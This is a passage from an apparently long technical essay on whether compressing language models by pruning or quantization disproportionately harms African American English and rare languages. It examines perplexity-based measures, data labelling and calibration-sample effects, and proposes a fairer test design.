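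For tweets, whether the ratio rises or falls depends strongly on the pruning method. Magnitude pruning raised it in all 16 Llama-2 versions pruned that way. SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM lowered it in all 18 versions where they removed 60 percent of the weights or used the 2:4 or 4:8 pattern. A study that tested only one of these methods could have reported a firm increase or a firm decrease, depending on the method.

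Quantization gives a more consistent result. All 11 quantized versions with usable figures, including those of Tülu-2, lost slightly more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned tweets, and slightly less on AAE literature than on other books. Neither difference exceeded 0.015 in any version.

There should be 12 such versions, but the figures for Tülu-2-7B with GPTQ are an exact copy of those for Llama-2-7B with GPTQ. If they were correct, quantization would have improved Tülu's perplexity on AAE tweets from 35.13 to 30.93. Two of the WikiText-2 figures also look wrong. AWQ appears to improve Llama-2-13B's perplexity from 4.88 to 4.87, although its perplexity on another sample of Wikipedia got worse. GPTQ appears to raise Llama-2-7B's perplexity by 18 percent on WikiText-2 but by only 5 percent on the other sample. In the table for compressed Llama-2-7B models, the headings for compression rate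 and pruning structure are swapped, but this does not affect the perplexities.

### Why the difference in perplexity nearly always grows

Researchers who study health inequality have the same problem when a disease becomes more common in two groups at once. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the difference and the ratio move in opposite directions. Their condition also applies to perplexity. Let p be the original perplexity on AAE, q the original perplexity on the comparison text, and δp and δq the increases. The difference grows whenever δp is larger than δq, but the ratio grows only if

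$$\delta p - \delta q > (p-q)\,\frac{\delta q}{q}$$

The right side is how much the difference must grow for the ratio to stay the same. For Llama-2-7B with Wanda at 60%, that is 9.46 × 26.68 / 20.22, or 12.48. The difference grew by only 9.40, so the ratio fell. With SparseGPT at 50%, the difference had to grow by 2.24 and grew by 3.31, so the ratio rose.

Moonesinghe and Beckles also calculated how often the difference would grow by chance. They assumed that each group's rate rises by a random percentage between 0 and 100, with neither group more likely to get the larger increase in percentage terms. If one rate starts at 1.5 times the other, the difference still grows about two-thirds of the time. The AAE tweets start at almost exactly that disadvantage in perplexity, so a growing difference is weak evidence that compression harms AAE disproportionately.

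Health researchers still consider the difference useful. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of obesity among American men. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the rate rose from 13.8 to 24.1 percent among the less educated and from 8.6 to 17.1 percent among the more educated. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. Harper and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures is partly a moral decision, and that relying on the ratio alone treats equality as the only thing that matters, even if everyone's health is getting worse.

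*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) defends using the ratio in machine learning, on the grounds that a difference doesn't account for how common errors were to begin with. If a system fails 3 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, the difference is only two percentage points, although the first group's failure rate is three times as high.

### Which measure to use

The argument for using the difference is weaker for perplexity than for disease. A 7-point difference in obesity rates means 7 more people with obesity in every hundred, but a difference in perplexity is not a comparable count. An increase in perplexity from 20 to 30 raises log-loss by 0.405, whereas an increase from 370 to 380 raises it by 0.027, although both add 10.

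The difference also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In all four compressed versions of Llama-2-7B in the tables, perplexity rose by more points on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones. But measured by the typical probability of the correct token, White-aligned tweets lost more in all four. With SparseGPT, that probability fell from 4.9 to 4.0 percent on White-aligned tweets and from 3.4 to 2.6 percent on AAE tweets. The ratio avoids this problem because dividing two perplexities gives the same comparison as dividing two probabilities.

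The rise in log-loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, is the best measure of whether compression harmed one kind of text more than another, because equal rises mean that the typical probability of the correct token shrank by the same factor on both.

Judging how unequal a compressed model is requires the whole gap in log-loss, including the part that existed before compression. Llama-2-7B with AWQ would look fair in a table of perplexity ratios alone because it has almost no disproportionate loss, but its gap is 0.387.

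Someone choosing a model for AAE speakers needs to know its perplexity on AAE more than either measure of the gap. Of the pruned versions in the tables, the one pruned with Wanda at 60% has the narrowest gap, yet its perplexity on AAE tweets is 65.76, compared with 37.78 for SparseGPT at 50%. The gap narrowed only because performance on White-aligned tweets declined even more. A health study, *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found that both ratios and differences tend to vary with the overall level of an outcome, and concluded that neither is useful without that level.

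For counts of correct answers, by contrast, a loss of 20 is meaningful whatever the starting score, so it makes sense to report the number lost alongside a retention rate like the one Wu and Semenova used for facts.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Log-loss is an average per token, so it also depends on how many tokens a text is split into. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) measured quantized models on news in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. Because these languages differ in spelling and tokenization, the paper reports each result relative to the same model's perplexity before quantization. This removes the original gap between languages, but not all of the effect of tokenization.

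Suppose the same sentence takes 10 tokens in one language and 20 in another, and compression adds 2 nats to its total loss in each. Loss per token rises by 0.2 in the first language and 0.1 in the second, so perplexity is multiplied by 1.22 and 1.11 respectively. Compression seems to do less damage in the second language, although the sentence's total loss rises by the same amount in both.

One solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation of a project that trains language models, describes this measure, bits per byte:

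$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the token count from the measure. Bytes should work well for comparing two varieties of English, which use nearly the same characters, but they are not neutral between all languages. An accented Yoruba vowel, for example, takes more bytes than a plain English one.

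Even a small correction for AAE's extra tokens per word could change some of the results for tweets. Yang measured 0.07 more tokens per word in AAE, or about 5 percent more if a standard word averages 1.3 tokens. Pruning Llama-2-7B by 60% with Wanda raised its log-loss by 0.796 per token on AAE tweets. Increasing that by 5 percent gives about 0.84, which matches the rise on White-aligned tweets and would erase AAE's small apparent advantage in the pruned model. Yang's figure comes from other texts, so it shows only the likely size of the correction.

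### How large must the extra loss be?

Xu and colleagues tested whether pruning significantly raised a model's perplexity, and found that all four methods did so once they had removed 30 percent of Llama-2-13B's weights. They did not test whether perplexity rose more on AAE than on the comparison text.

Such a test should pair the results from the two versions of a model, since both are scored on the same text. The documentation for *Perplexity*, a tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, shows how much this helps. It gives Llama-2-7B in a 4-bit format a perplexity on Wikipedia of 5.877 ± 0.033, which is 0.083 higher than the original model's. If the two models' uncertainties were independent, the uncertainty of the increase would be about 0.046, and the increase could easily be chance.

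They are far from independent, because a passage that is hard for the original model is nearly always hard for the quantized one. The two perplexities have a correlation ρ of 0.9971. If each has an uncertainty σ, the uncertainty of the increase is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} = 0.033 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.0029} \approx 0.0025$$

The increase is more than 30 times this size. As a ratio, it is 1.0142, with an uncertainty of 0.0004.

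The extra loss on AAE is the difference between two such rises. Since the rises come from separate sets of tweets, the uncertainty of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties. If each rise in log-loss had an uncertainty of 0.0004, the extra loss would have an uncertainty of about 0.0006. AWQ's extra loss of 0.003 on AAE tweets would then be real, but it would increase the original gap by less than 1 percent.

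The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the llama.cpp calculation treats tokens as independent, but words in the same tweet are related, and so are tweets by the same person. A better estimate would repeatedly draw authors at random, with all their tweets or books, and recalculate the extra loss each time. Researchers should also repeat the compression with different calibration samples, because more test text would not show whether a single run went wrong, as may have happened with Wanda on Tülu-2-7B.

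The uncertainty of a perplexity estimate also depends on the amount of text, shrinking with the square root of the number of tokens. Wu and Semenova measured perplexity on at most 8,192 tokens of WikiText-2, about one-fortieth of the number Xu and colleagues list for that dataset, so their uncertainty should be roughly six times as large. Their sample is adequate for detecting heavy damage to a model but not for comparing small losses between dialects.

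The same average rise can also come from different kinds of damage. When llama.cpp's developers quantized the newer Llama-3-8B to 4 bits, the median change in the correct token's probability was close to zero. But that probability fell by at least 19.6 percentage points for the worst-affected 1 percent of tokens and rose by at least 12.1 points for the most improved 1 percent. Comparing these extremes for AAE and White-aligned tweets would show whether compression made predictions generally noisier or badly damaged a few of them.

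The nearly equal losses in the two dialects at 4 bits may not hold for newer models. They were measured in Llama-2 and Tülu-2, which seem to tolerate quantization better. In the llama.cpp figures, the same 4-bit format raised perplexity by 1.4 percent in Llama-2-7B and 2.8 percent in Llama-3-8B. A coarser format of roughly 3 bits raised it by 11 and 56 percent.

### Collapsed models

When magnitude pruning removed 60 percent of Llama-2-7B's weights, perplexity on AAE tweets reached 98,180. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a program that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The pruned model did worse because it often gave high probabilities to wrong tokens.

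Perplexity on the White-aligned tweets was 14,166. Log-loss rose by 8.10 on the AAE tweets and 6.55 on the White-aligned tweets, a difference of 1.55. On the books, it rose by 5.61 for AAE literature and 5.81 for the comparison books, so AAE lost slightly less. Neither result is strong evidence about dialect, because the model's errors depend on which wrong tokens it assigns high probability.

Collapsed models can also dominate an average. Over the five levels of magnitude pruning from 10 to 50 percent, the average extra loss on AAE tweets in Llama-2-7B is 0.22. Including the 60 percent level doubles it to 0.44. On accuracy tests, by contrast, collapse tends to shrink the gap between groups, because a collapsed model scores near chance on every kind of text, and the model may appear fairer as a result.

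Researchers should therefore report collapsed models separately and leave them out of averages. They should set the cutoff for collapse before comparing dialects, using some other text or task, to avoid choosing one that gives the answer they want. Here, a truthfulness test provides a fairly clear cutoff. A classifier labeled 92.7 percent of the original Llama-2-7B's answers informative, compared with 90.3 percent after magnitude pruning removed half the weights and 41.5 percent after it removed 60 percent.

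The half-pruned version had not collapsed by that standard, and its large extra loss on AAE tweets deserves an explanation. But its perplexity on Wikipedia had nearly tripled, and few developers would release it because SparseGPT could remove as many weights with far less damage.

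## Are the texts alike in everything but the dialect?

A comparison between two texts is evidence about dialect only if the texts differ in little else. Tweets and Wikipedia articles differ in much besides dialect. Before compression, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 29.68 on the AAE tweets that Xu and colleagues used and 5.47 on WikiText-2, a gap of 1.69 in log-loss. But its perplexity on White-aligned tweets is 20.22, so 1.31 of that gap is between White-aligned tweets and WikiText-2, and only 0.38 is between the two sets of tweets. Attributing the whole gap to dialect would overstate the dialect gap more than fourfold.

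The choice of comparison text can also reverse a conclusion about compression. After pruning with Wanda removed 60 percent of the same model's weights, performance fell more on AAE tweets than on Wikipedia, but less than on White-aligned tweets.

### What else differs

Formatting alone can greatly affect perplexity. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code in *Paloma*. A model they trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection, but its perplexity can be as low as 14 on papers from another. The first collection keeps the papers' typesetting code, which C4 mostly lacks.

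Length matters because a model has little context for a text's opening words. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) is the source of both sets of tweets. Its sampled messages averaged 9.4 words, but those its model rated most strongly African American averaged 7.1. Suppose compression raises log-loss by 0.3 on each of a message's first five tokens and by 0.1 on each later token, whatever the dialect. The average rise is then 0.24 for a 7-token message and 0.20 for a 10-token one. That difference of 0.04 is larger than the extra loss of 0.029 that Llama-2-7B showed on AAE tweets when SparseGPT removed half its weights.

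AAE tweets also contain online abbreviations, such as "dwn" and "dnt", that are unrelated to AAE grammar or pronunciation. A dictionary of 627,685 words lacked 79 percent of the words most typical of the African American-aligned tweets, compared with 58 percent of those most typical of the White-aligned tweets. A compressed model might therefore do worse on AAE tweets simply because it processes unusual spelling poorly.

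One check is to add random errors to text and test the model on that too. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this with uncompressed models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Average perplexity was 882 on the noisy text and 339 on AAE, so AAE was not just noise to the models. The gap depends on how much noise the researchers add, but the same control would be useful after compression.

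Both sets of tweets are from 2013, though they may differ in topic. The books are less well matched. Xu and colleagues compared AAE literature with public-domain books, which are mostly old and may appear many times in a model's training data. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perplexity was several points lower on test documents that had near-copies in the training data.

In 60 of the 70 compressed versions of Llama-2, log-loss rose more on the comparison books than on AAE literature. This odd result might have occurred because the model had partly memorized those books and compression damages memorized passages more than ordinary prediction. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A researcher could start by giving the uncompressed model the openings of passages and checking how often it continues them word for word.

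### How the tweets got their labels

Blodgett and colleagues used the racial makeup of the places people tweeted from to identify dialect, rather than asking people which dialect they spoke. They began with 16 billion messages from 2013 and kept those with map coordinates in the United States. They removed retweets, links and posts by people with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they then averaged the racial makeup of the census block groups the tweets came from, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

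Location was only the starting point. A statistical model assigned every word in every message to one of four categories, which corresponded to the census figures for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the chance of assigning a word to category k is proportional to

$$p(\text{word}\mid k)\times\frac{m_k+10\,\pi_k}{m+10}$$

Here m is the number of other words in the message, m_k is how many of them are currently in category k, and π_k is that group's share of the population where the user tweets. The program went through all the words 300 times, updating each category's vocabulary as it went.

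Suppose a user's areas are 20 percent Black and 70 percent white, and the other eight words in a message are split evenly between those two categories. The fraction is (4 + 2)/18, or 0.33, for the African American category and (4 + 7)/18, or 0.61, for the white one. Ignoring the other two categories, a word equally common in both has a 35 percent chance of going to the African American category. A word ten times as common in the African American category has an 85 percent chance, so vocabulary can outweigh location.

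The African American-aligned set contains every tweet by users whose vocabulary was estimated to be at least 80 percent from the African American category and less than 5 percent from the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. It has 830,000 tweets, and the White-aligned set has 7.3 million. The labels capture real dialect. The AAE construction in "I be tripping" was about 12 times as common in the first set as in the second, and "gone" or "gon" for the future was 14 times as common.

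The labels also contain errors. People tweet away from home, and a neighborhood's makeup does not determine any resident's race, so Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy". Each label applies to a user, so it also covers that person's tweets in standard English. If a fifth of the AAE set were really standard English, a true extra loss of 0.05 would be measured as 0.04. But the 80 percent cutoff excludes people who use AAE only occasionally, which probably makes the remaining text less standard than most AAE speakers' writing and so widens the measured gap.

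The label does not establish a speaker's race, since many African Americans do not speak AAE and some AAE speakers are not African American. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) also note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that Black, Hispanic and younger people were overrepresented among Twitter's early users. A result from these tweets applies to casual online writing in 2013 and may not hold for a Black American's job application or medical question.

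Filtering the data by language can introduce another error. A popular language-identification program classified 13.2 percent of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6 percent of the White-aligned ones. Blodgett and colleagues checked 300 tweets that this program and Twitter's own had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Filtering the test set this way would remove a larger share of the AAE tweets, probably including many of the most distinctive ones.

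### Tokens, words and bytes

AAE spellings often split into more tokens, so an equal rise per token is a larger rise per word. To convert log-loss per token to bits per byte, multiply by the number of tokens per byte and divide by ln 2:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{log-loss per token}}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Suppose a passage has 100 words in each variety. The AAE version has 0.07 more tokens per word, the average difference Yang measured, and is slightly shorter in bytes because of its spelling. Compression raises log-loss by 0.24 per token in both versions.

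| | Standard version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 130 | 137 |
| Bytes | 520 | 500 |
| Rise per token | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Rise for the whole passage | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| Rise per word | 0.312 | 0.329 |
| Rise in bits per byte | 0.087 | 0.095 |

AAE's loss is the same as the other dialect's per token, but 5 percent larger per word and 10 percent larger per byte. About half of the per-byte difference comes from AAE's shorter spelling, so bytes are not entirely neutral between dialects either. If the two versions mean the same thing, the fairest comparison is the rise in loss over the whole passage.

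Grammar can also distort average loss. AAE allows "she at work" where standard English has "she is at work". If a model gives both sentences a total loss of 9, the average loss per token is 3 for the three-token AAE sentence and 2.25 for the four-token standard one. The perplexities are 20.1 and 9.5, even though the model assigns the sentences equal probability. Leaving out an easily predicted word like "is" raises the average over the remaining words.

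The direction of the correction for token count depends on the dialect. In Yang's tests, Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than standard American English, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. For the latter two, an equal rise per token would therefore be a smaller rise over the whole passage than in standard American English.

### What Paloma controls

Paloma includes the same two sets of tweets and sets rules for comparing models on them fairly. Magnusson and colleagues recommend giving all the models the same vocabulary, so that they split text identically. If that is impossible, they compare models in bits per byte, which they consider only a partial solution. They aim for at least 100,000 tokens of each kind of text, a minimum they chose by measuring how much perplexity varied between samples. Each document goes into the model separately, so one tweet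 cannot serve as context for the next. They also fixed an error in the copy of the tweets used by *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which had turned emojis into strings of code.

To keep test text out of training, they deleted any training document that contained an exact copy of a test paragraph. This removed 2.8 percent of the documents in the Pile and 0.01 percent of those in C4. But the check did not cover paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, which probably include most of the tweets.

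Several of these controls are automatic in a study of compression, because a model and its compressed version have the same vocabulary and training data. Differences in topic and length are harder to control for, and Paloma does not match the two sets of tweets on either.

Magnusson and colleagues also average the loss separately for each string in the vocabulary, since about 5 percent of the strings account for roughly half of the total loss. This measure could be used to compare only strings common to both dialects, such as "you" and "the". That would remove most differences in spelling, though the surrounding words would still differ.

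### The same meaning in two varieties

A better approach is to test a model on two versions of the same text. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit posts and comments, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four AAE speakers rewrote them in the English of white Americans, keeping the meaning and tone as close as possible. The two versions totaled 5,632 and 5,665 words. The researchers then hid phrases and measured how well GPT-3 and two smaller models predicted them. Perplexity was generally higher in AAE, especially for verb phrases, where much of the dialect's distinctive grammar occurs.

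Rewriting a text in standard English controls for topic but can change more than dialect. "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone" became "Since Red is gone, my head is gone", which adds the verb but also removes the all-caps. The rewritten texts also contained fewer offensive words, an average of 0.25 each instead of 0.33. In the tweets, the standard versions were longer, averaging 15.0 words instead of 13.6.

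The collection is also small, with roughly 7,300 tokens in each variety, about one forty-fifth the size of WikiText-2. At that size, the llama.cpp figures for a 4-bit model imply an uncertainty of about 0.004 in the extra loss on AAE. The sample would therefore be large enough to detect a difference of 0.03 but not AWQ's 0.003, and pruning would probably make the estimate noisier.

Automatic conversion can supply as much text as a researcher wants. Older programs apply grammatical rules and often produce awkward sentences. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead gave a language model instructions and examples for 11 features of AAE grammar. AAE speakers preferred its output to an earlier converter's in 74 to 79 percent of comparisons, and rated its realism 7.97 out of 10, compared with 7.62. When the researchers converted questions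 back to standard English, 93.7 percent kept their meaning.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out phonetic spellings such as "dat", which helps isolate grammar but makes the text less like what many people write online. Text written by one language model may also be unusually easy for another to predict. Conversion is most useful for changing one feature at a time, for example by leaving out "is", to see which features a compressed model handles worse.

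### The same words after two contexts

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test. The researchers took 17,479 of the AAE tweets, each at least 10 words long, and had a Gemini model translate them into standard English and then back into AAE. They split both texts in each pair into a context and a continuation and tried all four combinations of dialect. For example, the context "But I ain't doing no dishes" could be followed by "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

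All six models tested, with 14 to 70 billion weights, had lower perplexity on the standard English continuations than on the AAE ones, even after an AAE context. The researchers took this as a preference for "correcting" AAE, but part of the gap probably comes from the translation into standard English, which tends to remove odd spellings and abbreviations that White-aligned tweets keep. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a perplexity of 123.9 on AAE and 26.7 on standard English, a ratio of 4.6, while Llama-2-7B's ratio between AAE and White-aligned tweets was 1.47, though the models and scoring differ. Gemma-3 also favored the AAE continuation when the researchers asked it directly which was better after an AAE context, choosing it 63.4 percent of the time despite its higher perplexity on AAE.

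The same four probabilities can provide a cleaner measure. Write x for the context, y for the continuation, and A or S for AAE or standard English:

$$C=\big[\ln p(y_A\mid x_A)-\ln p(y_A\mid x_S)\big]+\big[\ln p(y_S\mid x_S)-\ln p(y_S\mid x_A)\big]$$

Each bracket compares the same continuation after two contexts, so the effects of its spelling, length and number of tokens cancel. Suppose the AAE continuation has a log-probability of −14 after the AAE context and −17 after the standard one, while the standard continuation has −10 and −9. The AAE continuation is less probable in both contexts, but the brackets are 3 and 1, so the model uses the dialect of the context. If compression reduced the 3 to 1.5 and left the 1 unchanged, the model would have lost half the benefit of an AAE context and none of the benefit of a standard one.

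The paper's overall score instead adds up how much more probable the standard continuation is in each of the two contexts, which gives 12 in this example. That total still reflects every difference between the two continuations, including the effects of translation.

### Text about groups of people

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used perplexity to test a model on text about particular groups. Their paper, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied methods for making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on AAE versions of the same tweets, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

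One method steers the model away from text that a toxicity classifier classifies as toxic. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Log-loss rose by 0.74 and 1.46, so the increase was about twice as large for the second group. With another method, perplexity on AAE went from about three times that on White-aligned English before detoxification to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

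These figures are not evidence that compression would cause the same harm. Xu, Pathak and colleagues traced the harm to the data used by the detoxification methods, in which people had too often labeled AAE and mentions of minorities as toxic. Pruning and quantization use no such labels. The tweets about minorities also differed in topic from the comparison tweets, so words other than the mentions of minorities might explain part of the difference.

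No published study appears to have run this test on pruned or quantized models. Wu and Semenova measured perplexity only on WikiText-2. Xu and colleagues' 2024 compression study measured it by dialect but used stereotype and toxicity tests for text about groups. Hua and colleagues counted changed answers and found that most quantized models' written responses diverged from the original model's wording within the first quarter of the response. This makes free responses hard to compare word by word, whereas perplexity on a fixed text measures both models on the same words.

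### A fair test of compression

Existing texts are enough to begin a fair test of dialect. The 346 pairs from Deas, Grieser and colleagues were rewritten from AAE into standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* lists another 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers rewrote in standard English, and about 1,200 standard English reasoning questions that AAE speakers rewrote in AAE. An effect of rewriting should change direction between the first two sets and the third, while an effect of dialect should not.

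The test could run as follows:

1. Prepare two copies of every pair, one as written and one with the same treatment of capitals, punctuation and emojis in both versions. Add a third version of each text, in standard English with random spelling errors.
2. Choose at least one older and one newer model. Compress each by plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, and by magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT at 30 and 50 percent. Repeat the calibrated methods with five random samples from the same source.
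3. Score each passage separately, before and after compression, and record its total loss.
4. Calculate the extra loss on AAE, E, from the rise Δ in each passage's total loss and the number of words n in its standard version:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i\left(\Delta_i^{\text{AAE}}-\Delta_i^{\text{standard}}\right)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

5. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole pairs at random, grouped by author where possible, and recalculating E.
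6. Calculate C for the same models, using the translated tweets.

In the 100-word example above, E is (32.9 − 31.2)/100, or 0.017 per word. Both versions use the same denominator, so shorter spelling or a missing "is" can't create a difference by changing an average. If the misspelled standard text loses as much as AAE does, the problem is probably unusual spelling in general rather than dialect.

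Text about groups needs a different kind of pair. A researcher could write sentences that differ in one word, such as "My Muslim neighbor fixed the fence" and "My Lutheran neighbor fixed the fence", and score only the words after "neighbor", which are identical in both. Any extra loss must then come from the change of group. Several hundred varied sentences for each group would be better than a few templates, because one odd sentence could dominate the result from a small set.

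If E were clearly positive in all three sets and under most methods, that would support the view that compression harms underrepresented text most. If E stayed near zero while the original gap remained wide, compression would mainly preserve that gap. If the sign of E depended on the method or model, developers would have to test each compressed model they release.

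## Is the cause the calibration text or rarity in training?

A larger loss on underrepresented text could come from the calibration text or from the model's training. English calibration text can make the weights that matter most for Swahili look unimportant, so the compression method removes them or rounds them badly. Alternatively, a model trained on little Swahili may have learned it weakly and have few spare weights to take over when some are removed. Tran and colleagues give one mathematical version of this second explanation, a bound in which a small group's loss can slope more steeply around the trained weights.

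A developer can replace a calibration sample in minutes, but changing what a model has learned requires more training. If the sample causes the extra loss on underrepresented text, a better sample should remove it, and methods that use no sample should not produce it. If rarity in training is the cause, the extra loss should remain in both cases.

### How Wanda can remove a dialect feature

AAE uses "be" for habitual actions, so "she be working late" means she often works late. Suppose one input to a layer is large only when this construction occurs, and Wanda has to remove two of the four weights in a row of the layer's weight matrix. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input over the calibration text.

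In a sample of 10,000 tokens of standard English, the dialect input is about 0.02 at every token, so its norm is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. Suppose AAE text containing ten habitual "be"s replaces 1,000 of those tokens, and the input has a value of 4 at each "be". The squares then add up to about 164, and the norm rises to 12.8. The other three inputs respond equally to both kinds of text.

| Input | Weight | Norm, English only | Score | Norm, with AAE | Score |
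|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| C | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| habitual "be" | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 11.5 |

With the English sample, Wanda removes C and the dialect weight, even though the dialect weight is the largest of the four. With the mixed sample, it keeps the dialect weight and removes B and C. Removing the dialect weight would change the layer's output by 3.6 at every habitual "be" and by almost nothing elsewhere, while removing B changes it by about 0.08 at a typical token of any text. Keeping the dialect weight instead of B therefore adds a small error everywhere else.

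In this example, about 500 tokens of AAE, or 5 percent of the sample, would be enough to keep the weight. Real samples probably contain far less. Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up as little as 0.007 percent of documents in training collections. At that share, a standard calibration sample of 262,000 tokens would contain about 18 tokens of AAE on average.

Rarity in training can also produce this result. If habitual "be" had been so rare in training that the weight grew only to 0.3, the weight would score 3.8 even with the mixed sample, and Wanda would still remove it. A common pattern may also have several inputs that carry nearly the same information, so losing one does little harm, while a rare pattern may depend on a single input. Real layers have thousands of inputs, and few are likely to respond to just one construction, so the effects would be more gradual.

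### Changing the language of the sample

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, tested the first explanation on BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7 billion weights. BLOOM suits this purpose because its developers published how much text it learned from in each language. Zeng and colleagues removed half the weights with Wanda, first using 256 passages of English web text and then using 256 passages in 20 languages. In the second sample, each language had roughly the same share as in BLOOM's training data, with a minimum of one passage. English had 87 passages, Arabic 13 and Igbo 1. They then measured perplexity on BBC news articles. These are the increases for some of the languages:

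| Language | Training text | English sample | Proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 15% | 14% |
| Chinese, simplified | 261 GB | 47% | 12% |
| Arabic | 75 GB | 103% | 14% |
| Gujarati | 1.2 GB | 758% | 43% |
| Chinese, traditional | 0.76 GB | 419% | 14% |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 324% | 58% |
| Igbo | 0.014 GB | 131% | 51% |

For Arabic, the calibration text explains all of the extra loss. Replacing English passages with thirteen Arabic ones, along with text in other languages, reduced the increase for Arabic from 103 percent to 14 percent, the same as for English. The change did not harm results in English. Swahili, Igbo and Gujarati also improved greatly but still lost three to four times as much as English.

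Comparing simplified and traditional Chinese helps to separate the two explanations. Zeng and colleagues measured the angle between two languages' vectors of input norms, which Wanda uses to rank weights. At an angle of zero, the rankings would be identical. Simplified and traditional Chinese are only 1 degree apart, and they are 10 and 11 degrees from English, so calibrating on English should cause about equally large errors in ranking their weights. But perplexity rose by 47 percent in simplified Chinese and by 419 percent in traditional Chinese, a difference that is hard to explain without rarity, since traditional Chinese had less than 1 percent as much training text.

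With the proportional sample, however, traditional Chinese lost only 14 percent, even though one of the 256 passages was in traditional characters. The 47 passages in simplified Chinese probably protected most of the weights it needed. Both causes therefore contributed here, since rarity in training made traditional Chinese more vulnerable to a poor calibration sample, and a suitable sample removed nearly all of the harm.

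The angles come from the model's first layer, before any pruning, so they may not describe deeper layers well. They also don't explain every result. Gujarati lost far more than Igbo with the English sample, although the two languages are about equally far from English and Gujarati had 85 times as much training text. Before pruning, BLOOM predicted Igbo less well than Gujarati, with a perplexity of 39.16 compared with 21.52, so it may have had less knowledge of Igbo to lose.

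A proportional sample is not the fairest choice for small languages. Zeng and colleagues chose it because the matrix H that SparseGPT and GPTQ use is a sum over all the training text:

$$H = H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n$$

A language with more text contributes more to the sum, so a proportional sample gives the best estimate of H for the training data as a whole. But a method that minimizes total error can still do poorly on a language with a tiny share of the data. Under Wanda, average perplexity was 64.70 with the English sample, 26.28 with the proportional sample, and 24.97 with about 13 passages from every language.

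### Giving each language its own sample

If rarity causes harm by itself, a rare language should lose more than English even when each gets a sample entirely in its own language. Zeng and colleagues' results allow this comparison for four languages. Each row below gives the rise in perplexity when the calibration text and the test text were in the same language:

| Language | Training text | Wanda | SparseGPT |
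|---|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 15% | 9% |
| Tamil | 8.0 GB | 17% | 8% |
| Urdu | 2.8 GB | 16% | 7% |
| Igbo | 0.014 GB | 31% | 6% |

Under Wanda, Tamil and Urdu did about as well as English, but Igbo lost about twice as much, even with an Igbo calibration sample. Igbo's log-loss rose by 0.84 with the English sample and by 0.27 with the Igbo one, while English log-loss rose by 0.14 with the English sample. Calibrating on Igbo therefore removed about four-fifths of Igbo's extra loss relative to English.

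The extra loss disappeared under SparseGPT. Igbo lost slightly less than English, even though English had about 34,000 times as much training text. Half of BLOOM's weights were evidently enough to preserve what it had learned of Igbo, so the rest of the loss under Wanda probably came from leaving the surviving weights unadjusted rather than from having too few weights.

Rarity still matters, because protecting one language harmed others. With the Igbo sample, SparseGPT raised perplexity by 19 percent in English, 36 percent in Swahili and 83 percent in Gujarati. The calibration sample for a model that serves all of these languages can't come entirely from one of them.

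Leaving a language out of the calibration sample also did more harm if the language was rare in training. Under Wanda, an English sample raised perplexity on Igbo by 131 percent, while an Igbo sample raised perplexity on English by 29 percent. Part of this difference could arise because web pages collected as Igbo may contain some English.

SparseGPT's adjustments can do great harm when the calibration sample is unsuitable. In a BLOOM model with 560 million weights, calibrating SparseGPT on English left English perplexity at 32.02 but raised Arabic perplexity above 100 trillion, because the adjustments fitted each layer's outputs to English. Wanda, calibrated on the same sample, left Arabic at 80.09. With the proportional sample, SparseGPT left Arabic at 47.57.

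### Quantization with and without calibration text

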